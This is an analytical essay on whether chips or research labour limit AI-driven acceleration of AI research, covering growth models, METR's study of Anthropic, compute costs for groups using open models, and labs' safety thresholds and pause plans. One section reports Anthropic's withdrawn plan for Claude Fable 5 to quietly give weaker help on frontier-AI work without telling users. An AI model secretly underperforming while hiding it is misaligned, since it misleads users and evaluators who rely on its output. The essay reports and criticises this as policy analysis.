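Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a multiplier for how much labs can learn from small experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the frontier's compute accurately predicts the full-size result, a lab can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. A fixed multiplier doesn't change their estimate of the elasticity. But if AI researchers became better than people at predicting large results from small ones, the multiplier would grow, and the same chips would support more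 research. This is one way extra labour could stand in for compute even if the second model is right.

Small experiments are enough to find some algorithmic improvements, but they can undervalue others. Muon, first tested on the tiny speedrun model, also worked in much larger ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that developers could have made about half of the innovations it catalogued even under a stringent compute cap, such as eight Nvidia H100 chips. But the Transformer's advantage over earlier designs grows with scale, so a small test understates it.

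A group with few chips will find it especially hard to judge improvements whose benefits depend on scale. Suppose a new design saves 2% of training compute in a small model, and the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in size. In a run 100,000 times larger, it would save 64%. A group that could do only the small run would have trouble distinguishing the 2% from random variation between seeds, and would probably drop the idea. It might also keep a trick that helps small models but does nothing for large ones.

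Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. They cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025) for the possibility that a shortage of training compute could also hold back capabilities. Their simplest measure of progress is the time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, and anyone with a few chips can benefit from the gain. But they say a fuller measure would have to allow for scale, since the saving could be larger or smaller on a frontier model.

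The experiments with AI agents don't settle the matter. In the speedrun, each agent improved a model of a single size, so the contest didn't test whether agents can choose small experiments whose results hold at large scale. That would be the most valuable research skill for a group that wants to work at the frontier on a small budget.

### AI researchers run on chips too

So far, labour and compute have been separate inputs, as they were when all researchers were human. Automation breaks the separation. In Whitfill and Wu's model, once an AI system can do a researcher's job, total research labour becomes

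$$L = H + \frac{A \times K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

where H is human labour, K_inf is inference compute, c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher, and A is the quality of the algorithms. A group gets more AI researchers by buying more chips or by finding ways to get more out of each chip.

The earlier comparison assumed that the small group could match a lab's research labour. An open model gives the group the same automated researcher, but it can run only as many copies as its chips allow. If it has a hundredth of the lab's compute for both inference and experiments, it has about a hundredth of both research inputs. Leaving aside human labour, its research effort is then about 1% of the lab's at any elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments. Easy substitution no longer helps the small group if both inputs depend on the same small stock of chips.

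Running a large workforce of AI agents is expensive even if the model's weights are free. The agents in Anthropic's safety trial cost a little over $22 an hour to run, so 10,000 of them working around the clock would cost about $1.9 billion a year. An open model may be cheaper to run, and prices keep falling, but a workforce comparable to a frontier lab's would still be a major expense.

Doubling research effort may less than double the rate of progress, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way and duplicate work. This can help the small group in Whitfill and Wu's model, which represents the effect with an exponent, λ, of at most 1. If λ were 0.5, a group making 1% of a lab's effort would progress 10% as fast from the same starting point. It would still be far behind, but a tenth of a frontier lab's pace might be enough for some purposes.

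Tadepalli (2026) examines the supply of AI labour in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research each unit of inference compute yields on those tasks. Most earlier models combined the two, which implies that enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

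In his model, research accelerates by itself only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone give a lab more AI researchers for the tasks AI can already do, but people still have to do the rest. Capability gains alone let AI do more tasks, but the same chips have to be divided among them. He measures each kind of progress by how many times it doubles when total research effort doubles, and a figure above 1 is fast enough. He estimates 3.45 for capability (interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both were fast enough in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency was the weaker in 80%.

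That 49% accounts only for shortages of inference compute. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, and including them would probably lower the figure. Even with those left out, his central estimates have AI learning to do new research tasks faster than developers make those tasks cheap to run. If that is right, a group with a good open model and few chips would run short of AI working hours before it had to pay for an experiment.

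### The feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces in a model of how AI improves AI. In what they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. There is also an older, simpler loop, in which each discovery makes the next one easier or harder to find.

They measure the strength of every link as an elasticity in the ordinary sense: the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress speeds up by itself, with no additional people or chips, if

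$$\varepsilon_{\text{old ideas} \to \text{new ideas}} + \left(\varepsilon_{\text{algorithms} \to \text{capability}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{capability} \to \text{new ideas}}\right) > 1$$

Suppose that improving algorithms by 1% directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.4% and also raises capability by 0.5%. If a 1% rise in capability increases discovery by 0.8%, the core loop through capability has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Adding the direct effect gives a total of 0.8, which is below 1, so growth gradually fades. If the effect of capability on discovery rises to 1.4%, the total becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates. But if the AI researchers then fill every available chip with experiments, that effect might fall back to 0.8%, and the acceleration would end.

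The first term is unlikely to be enough by itself. It has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms have found the same. Whitfill and Wu point out that if it were above 1, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

Cunningham and colleagues list experiment compute as one of several inputs that could weaken the loop, along with human labour, inference compute, data and training compute. If AI could do every research task except one, the people who did that task would become the bottleneck, however many chips a lab had. The loop can also be strong for only some kinds of research. AI might become excellent at optimising things that a computer can score but make little difference to other algorithmic improvements. The agents' results in the speedrun and in InnovationEval show a similar contrast.

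Cunningham and colleagues calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reported speedups among AI engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents became available. That is below the threshold, though the effect seems to be growing. They call the 9% figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the reports behind it may be unreliable.

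The 9% figure also allows a rough estimate of how much productivity a group might lose by relying on open models. Epoch AI's average gap between open and closed models is about seven points. At 9% a point, compounded, a researcher with the best closed model would be about 1.8 times as productive as one with the best open model. This assumes that the gain per point is the same for everyone, which is doubtful. But a frontier lab might have a hundred times as many chips as the small group, which suggests that a shortage of chips would hurt the group much more than an older model would.

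### What happened inside Anthropic

Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, before AI did much research. METR's study of Anthropic is the closest outside look at what happened next. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

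METR's conclusion that the pace of progress had roughly doubled rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Much of the acceleration is also invisible to outsiders. Data that include unreleased models rule out a single jump with Claude Mythos as the only change of pace, but the public models alone could fit that explanation, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

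Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, but other factors probably mattered more when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

A doubling in the pace of progress may reflect a much larger increase in research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, infers the increase in labour from the doubling. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if better algorithms alone doubled the overall pace, algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and the elasticity is 1, labour must rise by the square of that speedup, to between four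 and nine times its previous level. Because easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, she thinks the multiple today may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve times.

Those numbers allow a crude and at best suggestive check on the elasticity. With experiment compute fixed and equal weights, 12 times the labour yields 1.8 times the effort at an elasticity of 0.5, 3.5 times at 1, and 5.3 times at 2.58. Cotra's two to three times falls between the first two results. If the staff are right about their speedup, labour is already a poor substitute for compute at Anthropic, and Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate looks much too optimistic. But people are bad at judging how much faster AI makes them, and if ideas are getting harder to find, progress would fall short of effort even with unlimited chips.

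Experiment compute probably grew too. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli considers all the compute used for research and development. In his formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI quadruples labour alone, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast, and if the lab also quadruples its research compute, progress becomes four times as fast. After allowing for growth in research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, and he concludes that the case for regulating research compute is stronger.

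The two accounts disagree partly about how much of the benefit to attribute to AI. If better AI led Anthropic to buy more chips, one could fairly attribute the benefit of those chips to AI as well. But Tadepalli's distinction matters a great deal for judging what an open model would do for a smaller organisation. Such an organisation could download a model to do the research labour but would have to pay for the compute, and without that compute it would get the 2.1 rather than the 4.

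METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This seems to be evidence against compute becoming the limit, but it is hard to know how strong, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic is also an unusual case, because it can keep buying chips and so may not notice a limit that would stop other companies.

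### Judgement and data

Coding has become cheap, but some other parts of research labour have not. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all share his view, estimates that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If output roughly doubled, most of the extra code went into parts of the work that were no longer limiting progress.

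How much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest depends on another elasticity, the one between research tasks. Tadepalli's October paper gives a formula for the most research that people could support if AI labour were unlimited. If AI can do 90% of tasks and no task can make up for another, the ceiling is ten times what people could do alone, as in a project whose last tenth takes as long as before. With the elasticity of 0.61 that he uses, the ceiling is more than 350 times, because extra work on the automated tasks partly compensates for less work on the human ones. Because the range is so wide, the share of automated tasks is a poor guide to how scarce talent will be. That scarcity depends more on whether an enormous amount of competent engineering can compensate for a mediocre choice of research question.

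More compute probably can't fully compensate for poor judgement about what to study. Running many experiments on a bad question only yields more information about that question. Poor judgement also wastes compute, as it did in InnovationEval when agents repeated nearly identical runs until one came out well. In a lab where compute is scarce, every such run displaces a useful one. When chips are expensive, a group can run fewer experiments, so it gains more from someone who knows which ones to run. This partly reverses the shift from talent to compute.

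It is harder to tell whether data would be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of good data as a possible limit on capabilities, but they also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has consisted of learning more from the same data. If so, data need not run out. Models can also produce training data and practice environments, and frontier labs already use them for this, so a small group short of data would mostly need more inference compute. More compute doesn't replace data from customers or from experts who check the results, which an established company can collect in the course of its business.

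Better data would narrow the disagreement, and companies already have most of it. Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Epoch AI broke down spending at three companies but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes regular figures on how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates compute. Several years of such figures from several labs would let researchers replace the fixed one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to rely on.

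For now, the third premise, that compute is what remains scarce, looks about half right. Engineering labour is becoming less of a limit on research, and compute more of one. That conclusion doesn't require a low elasticity of substitution, because AI labour uses chips even when it replaces experiments. But the evidence doesn't show that talent stops mattering. A group with an open model, a large cluster and nobody able to recognise a good result would waste much of the cluster, while a few excellent researchers with a small cluster could still find improvements that work at modest scale. They would need far more chips to test ideas that help only in very large models.

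## Who could use an open model to do frontier research?

Anyone who downloads an open model needs chips to run it and more chips for the experiments. A few American companies own most of the world's AI chips, but they rent many of them out. Whether a newcomer could do frontier research therefore depends on how much computing power it can pay for, and on how much it can achieve with that power without a frontier lab's staff.

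### Where the chips are

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could perform as many 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab about a million, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, 615,000. Some of these estimates are uncertain. Google DeepMind's figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the lab, its other AI products and its cloud customers.

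OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

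The five labs still leave a lot of compute for everyone else. If OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, the five labs together used between a third and a half of it. That would leave at least five million H100-equivalents, spread over many companies and uses. This fits Epoch AI's view that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts that at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents there. The two sites are closer in electricity. Horinger has 170 megawatts for its computing hardware and Colossus 2 has 946, so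 Huawei's chips deliver only about 40% as much compute per watt. (Colossus 2 is no longer first by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, ahead at 1,037 megawatts.)

Horinger's present capacity is slightly more than the 80,000 H100-equivalents that the largest site in Epoch AI's records had in August 2024. Huawei probably can't close this two-year gap by producing more chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, as China will produce in 2028, its chip output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

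### What an automated research group has to buy

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters takes at least 18 chips. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a group would need three servers, or 24 chips, to run the model. That leaves about half a terabyte for the model's working memory.

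EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price, 24 chips cost $66 an hour, or about $576,000 a year. One loaded copy of Kimi K3 can serve many agents at once, because the model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts" (separate blocks of parameters) at a time. For the price of a few salaries, a group can therefore run a team of AI engineers around the clock.

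Retraining the model is harder than running it. A standard training setup keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, so changing all of Kimi K3's weights would take 45 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 560 H100s, not counting working memory. Other methods need less memory because they train only a small add-on to the model, but they limit how much it can change.

The OpenRSI Index gives a realistic idea of what experiments cost. In this benchmark, led by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and a research group at Amazon, AI agents take over real model-development projects and try to beat the human recipe they started from. The benchmark is in early preview, so the three sample tasks below may still change.

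| Task | What the agent works on | H100-hours per run | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPIC Leaderboard | Training an image generator | 5,815 | $15,900 |
| Marin-Scaling-Ladder | Designing an optimiser for pre-training | 18,432 | $50,500 |
| Qwen-122B-RL-Merge | Post-training a language model | 20,864 | $57,200 |

A single run of the optimiser task uses about 27 times as many chip-hours as Kimi K3's best speedrun. The agent tests its optimiser on six models, which range from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Training the smallest takes 17.6 H100-hours and costs $48, while training the largest takes 2,932 H100-hours and costs about $8,000. The largest model accounts for four fifths of the cost of training all six, yet it has only about a thousandth as many parameters as Kimi K3.

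A frontier training run is far larger. The largest in *Power & grid demand*, a page that reproduces Epoch AI's data, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic, that run would take 350 million H100-hours and cost about $950 million at October's price. But not every frontier model needs that much compute. According to the same data, GPT-5 used an eighth as much, which would cost about $120 million.

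### Rising prices

The price of renting an H100 fell for two years and then began to rise. One-year contracts went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). On-demand H100s, which customers can rent without a contract, were sold out from February to April, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. List prices were still rising in the autumn. IntuitionLabs found that the cloud provider Runpod raised its rate from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October.

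The latest news suggests the opposite, at least in part. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), Elon Musk says rents are rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections between the chips and falling for smaller clusters that don't need them. Musk has an interest in saying this because SpaceX rents out large clusters, but it would explain how shortages and unsold servers can exist at the same time.

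A group with a fixed budget would have lost 28% of its experiments when contracts went from $1.70 to $2.35. That is a substantial loss, but it is small compared with the differences between actors, which run to factors of hundreds or thousands. Being unable to get chips at all is worse. Pan Lingfei reports in *AI算力成本节节攀升* ("AI computing costs keep climbing") that last summer's price increases hit on-demand customers hardest, most of them small and medium-sized, and that cloud providers may be steering servers towards large buyers. If Musk is also right, small experiments are getting cheaper while it is getting harder to find out which results hold in a large model.

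Rising spending by the largest companies probably limits who can do frontier research more than the price of compute does. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies this year. A group with a flat budget falls behind these companies even if compute becomes cheaper to rent.

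### How do Chinese labs keep up?

The Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K3 with much less hardware than American labs have, so chips don't decide everything. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that "in the end, it all comes down to compute", and in its scenario China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. But that is a small lag given the difference in hardware, and observers disagree about how Chinese companies stay so close.

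Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, attributes most of the difference between developers to skill. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he ranked developers by their best models in July 2026 and placed Moonshot third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta and Google DeepMind, with about a million chips or more each, came sixth and seventh. The ranking reflects a single week, and DeepMind's entry was a Flash model, from Google's line of smaller and faster models. Lambert had also visited Moonshot and was impressed by the team's culture. The Moonshot researchers were shocked when he joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-equivalents.

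Published methods also helped Moonshot build Kimi K3. The model uses Kimi Delta Attention to process long texts efficiently. This technique resembles Gated Delta Networks, which came out in late 2024 and built on an earlier design called Mamba. Academics did much of the work. Within two years, the idea had gone from papers to a frontier-scale model. Moonshot says its changes in architecture, training and data made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2.

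Others credit distillation. TheWhiteBox, another newsletter, guesses that American models train on 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones and argues that Chinese labs stay close despite this gap through distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly traced large-scale attempts to copy its models' behaviour to Chinese labs, but scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that nobody outside the labs knows how much these attempts helped. Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little to Kimi K3.

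The catch-up may also be smaller than it looks, because models can be tuned to public benchmarks and American labs can have stronger models they haven't released. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. People who follow the race also watch the labs whose gambles succeeded and forget the rest.

Skill must be a large part of why very few companies have made anything as good as Kimi K3. Thousands could read the same papers, and many could have collected outputs from the same closed models. Lambert gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American start-up whose first model he calls strong but not in Kimi K3's class. Luck could explain one success, but is a poor explanation for Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all staying within months of the frontier.

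How far a newcomer could get with an open model depends on why Chinese labs stay close to the frontier. The newcomer can read the published methods as easily as Moonshot can, and it can distil the open model, but having Moonshot's weights wouldn't give it Moonshot's skill. If Chinese labs stay close mainly because following is cheaper than inventing, as both Lambert and scaling01 suggest, a newcomer would get near the frontier the same way but no further, because it would have nobody left to follow.

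### What the weights leave out

A developer learns much that it never publishes, such as which promising ideas failed and what goes wrong in very large runs. Outsiders can't easily value this knowledge, though Anthropic thought some of it sensitive enough to redact from METR's study. For Z.ai, a rough upper limit on its value is $189 million, the part of the company's $216 million spending on research and development compute that didn't go to final training runs.

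AI researchers can rediscover some of this know-how, but only by experiment, so a group without it needs more chips than a group that has it. Papers only partly substitute for it, as the closed models' trouble with SDPO suggests.

Private data is a separate advantage. Lambert writes of Anthropic's "billion dollar budgets" for data and describes China's data industry as far behind. An open model can generate training examples, but it can't supply customer data, which a company can't collect until it has customers. Still, Moonshot came close to the frontier without an Anthropic-sized data budget, so it seems a good team can partly work around this disadvantage.

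### Four kinds of actor

The table below gives a rough comparison based on the prices above. The budgets of $1 million and $50 million are illustrative. The third row uses Z.ai's actual spending on research and development compute, converted at October's price, and the last row uses the roughly half of OpenAI's compute that went to research and development in 2025. An "experiment" is one run of OpenRSI's optimiser task. The small group pays for a copy of Kimi K3 first and spends the rest on experiments, while every other group uses half its chips to run AI researchers and half for experiments. The final column assumes the chips do nothing else.

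| Actor | H100-equivalents | Experiments a year | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, $1 million a year | 42 | 8 | 950 years |
| Start-up, $50 million a year | 2,100 | 500 | 19 years |
| Second-tier lab (Z.ai) | 9,000 | 2,100 | 4.4 years |
| State with one site like Horinger | 81,000 | 19,000 | 6 months |
| OpenAI, for comparison | 870,000 | 210,000 | 17 days |

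An open model gives a small group engineering work it could never have hired people to do, and trained weights that cost somebody else many millions of dollars. It doesn't help the group choose which eight experiments to run. The group could improve an existing model's post-training, since OpenRSI's post-training task costs less than $60,000, and that may be enough to make the model much better at one dangerous thing. But the group could not scale a new idea up from a small model to a frontier one.

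A start-up with $50 million a year can test hundreds of ideas, so it is limited more by the quality of its ideas. The open model supplies most of the engineering, and the founders have to supply research judgement, data and a reason for investors to keep funding them. Companies that start out in other businesses can go on to train large models. Cursor began by selling a coding tool, and Epoch AI's data put its Composer 2.5 at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost roughly $76 million at October's price. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, although Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as an open question.

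Cloud companies may gain the most, because they already have chips but lack researchers. The loss of rental income deters them from using those chips for their own research. Keeping 10,000 H100s would cost a provider about $240 million a year at October's rental price, and the provider would be competing with its best customers. SpaceX both trains Grok and rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

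Somebody else's open model adds less for a second-tier lab such as Z.ai or Moonshot. These labs already have good researchers and make their own open models, so they would benefit from automation in general rather than from access to another lab's model. They are also the best evidence that a lab can get close to the frontier with few chips. On the figures above, OpenAI could run about 100 times as many experiments as Z.ai, yet Z.ai's models are only months behind. Either following the leaders saves an enormous amount of exploration, or most of the extra experiments add little. These labs could plausibly do frontier research with much less compute than the leaders, even before open models are any good at research.

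A state can pay for a data centre like Horinger and direct its chips to one project, which no start-up can do. But China has too few chips, and Epoch AI describes the software for its domestic ones as buggy, poorly documented and unstable. It expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. An open model might help improve the software. Kimi K3 was among the best models at writing fast low-level code for graphics chips in scaling01's comparison, though skill with well-documented Nvidia hardware may not carry over to Huawei's. The state would still have to find people who can run a frontier project, and in China most of them already work for companies like Moonshot and DeepSeek.

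Talent and organisation therefore matter less for engineering, and about as much as before for everything else. An open model most helps organisations that already have thousands of chips and a few very good researchers. These outnumber frontier labs, but most are identifiable companies with investors and large computing bills. A group of strangers who downloaded the model and rented computing power on a credit card could do useful research on small models, or adapt a large one that somebody else had trained.

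## Do safety promises and pauses by leading labs still reduce risk?

A lab that keeps a safety promise can make its own models less dangerous whatever others do. It can slow the whole field only while no one else is close enough to take the lead. Most organisations outside the frontier labs don't have enough chips to do that, but a few come fairly close, and some of those, such as Moonshot, publish their models' weights.

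### Thresholds for automated research

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's description of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models' capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

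OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" when its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" when it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or when OpenAI makes a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. High calls for stronger security. At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and a higher one for AI that could do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. It calls for tighter protection of the weights and a reviewed safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable)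 before large-scale internal use.

It is hard to tell when a lab has crossed such a line. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

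METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's later study. Tadepalli's estimate that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration would count against Cotra's view, though "plausibly" is a low bar.

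The three companies also define their thresholds by what happens inside the company. Anthropic measures its own rate of progress, OpenAI compares a model's help with its own researchers' output in 2024, and Google DeepMind refers to Google's teams. A developer can't observe what an open model does for the people who download it, so these tests are hard to apply to an open release.

The responses also become less effective once similar weights are public. Protecting a model from thieves does little good if they can download an equivalent one, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index after 64 days. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if it confirms that the risks have changed and publicly says what it is doing. An open release could therefore lead a lab to weaken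 its promise, as well as give people a way around it.

### Limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to limit how much its customers could speed up frontier research. It announced the limits in the system card for Claude Fable 5, a document on the model's tests and safeguards. The model would give less effective help with building frontier language models, for example with AI chip design, pre-training pipelines or infrastructure for training across many machines (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

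Anthropic's safeguards for biology and hacking are visible to the user, but these would have worked without customers' knowledge, by changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies". The policy would also have spoiled research on AI, since an evaluator who got a poor result from Fable 5 couldn't have known whether the model or the safeguard caused it. Anthropic walked the policy back after what Willison calls widespread outrage from researchers.

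Suppose the limits on Fable 5 had stayed and had worked perfectly. A little under five months after Fable 5's release, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher in general ability. If its research skill matches that score, the limits would have kept Fable 5's level of research help from outsiders until then. Anthropic could have applied the same limits to every later model, so that outsiders always used models a few months behind the best closed one. By the rough estimate given earlier, they would then be a little over half as productive as researchers with the best closed model.

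That would handicap a start-up with plenty of chips but no strong model of its own. It would matter much less to Moonshot, which can use its own models, or to a small group, which would be limited by its chips first.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who wants the technology spread as widely as possible, objected to Anthropic's approach in a thread that Willison quotes. He argued that a lab with the best model should let everyone else use it but agree not to use it for frontier research itself. The frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and no company would gain a dangerous amount of power over the others. Anthropic had done the opposite by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while hindering anyone else who tried.

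Howard's definition soon breaks down, because a lab in second place could use the leader's model to overtake it and so advance the frontier. The new leader would then have to stop, but a third lab could do the same. His rule would spread progress among more companies and might slow it, but it wouldn't stop it. His point about power is harder to answer. Anthropic's own staff would have kept the full model, and its terms already barred customers from building competing models, so the limits served its business as well as its stated aim. Open models weaken that kind of control, which also reduces what the limits could have achieved.

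*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), written by a software engineer, goes further. It asks Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, but not of models they use only internally. Labs would probably earn less from each model, because anyone with the hardware could sell access to it, and would have less money to build the next one. But they would also have a strong reason to keep their best models to themselves, and the rest of the world would lose the few months it now gets between the release of a closed model and that of an open equivalent.

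### Plans to slow down together

Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted a way for leading developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together. According to Dawn, Anthropic's conditions for supporting a pause included agreement among several well-resourced frontier labs, rules on what would start and end the pause, and someone to oversee it. Anthropic said that a lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly "change who the front-runner is".

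The labs would also need a credible way to show that they had stopped. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic gave few specifics and pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The comparison is discouraging for open models, because inspectors could count missiles, whereas anyone can download an open model. OpenAI took a different position the same week, saying that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

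About 1,337 employees from all the major Western labs then signed a joint statement, according to *Import AI 467*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark. They included chief scientists and founders at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The statement warns that automated research could speed up AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories came from Western labs, while the companies that make the best open models are mostly Chinese.

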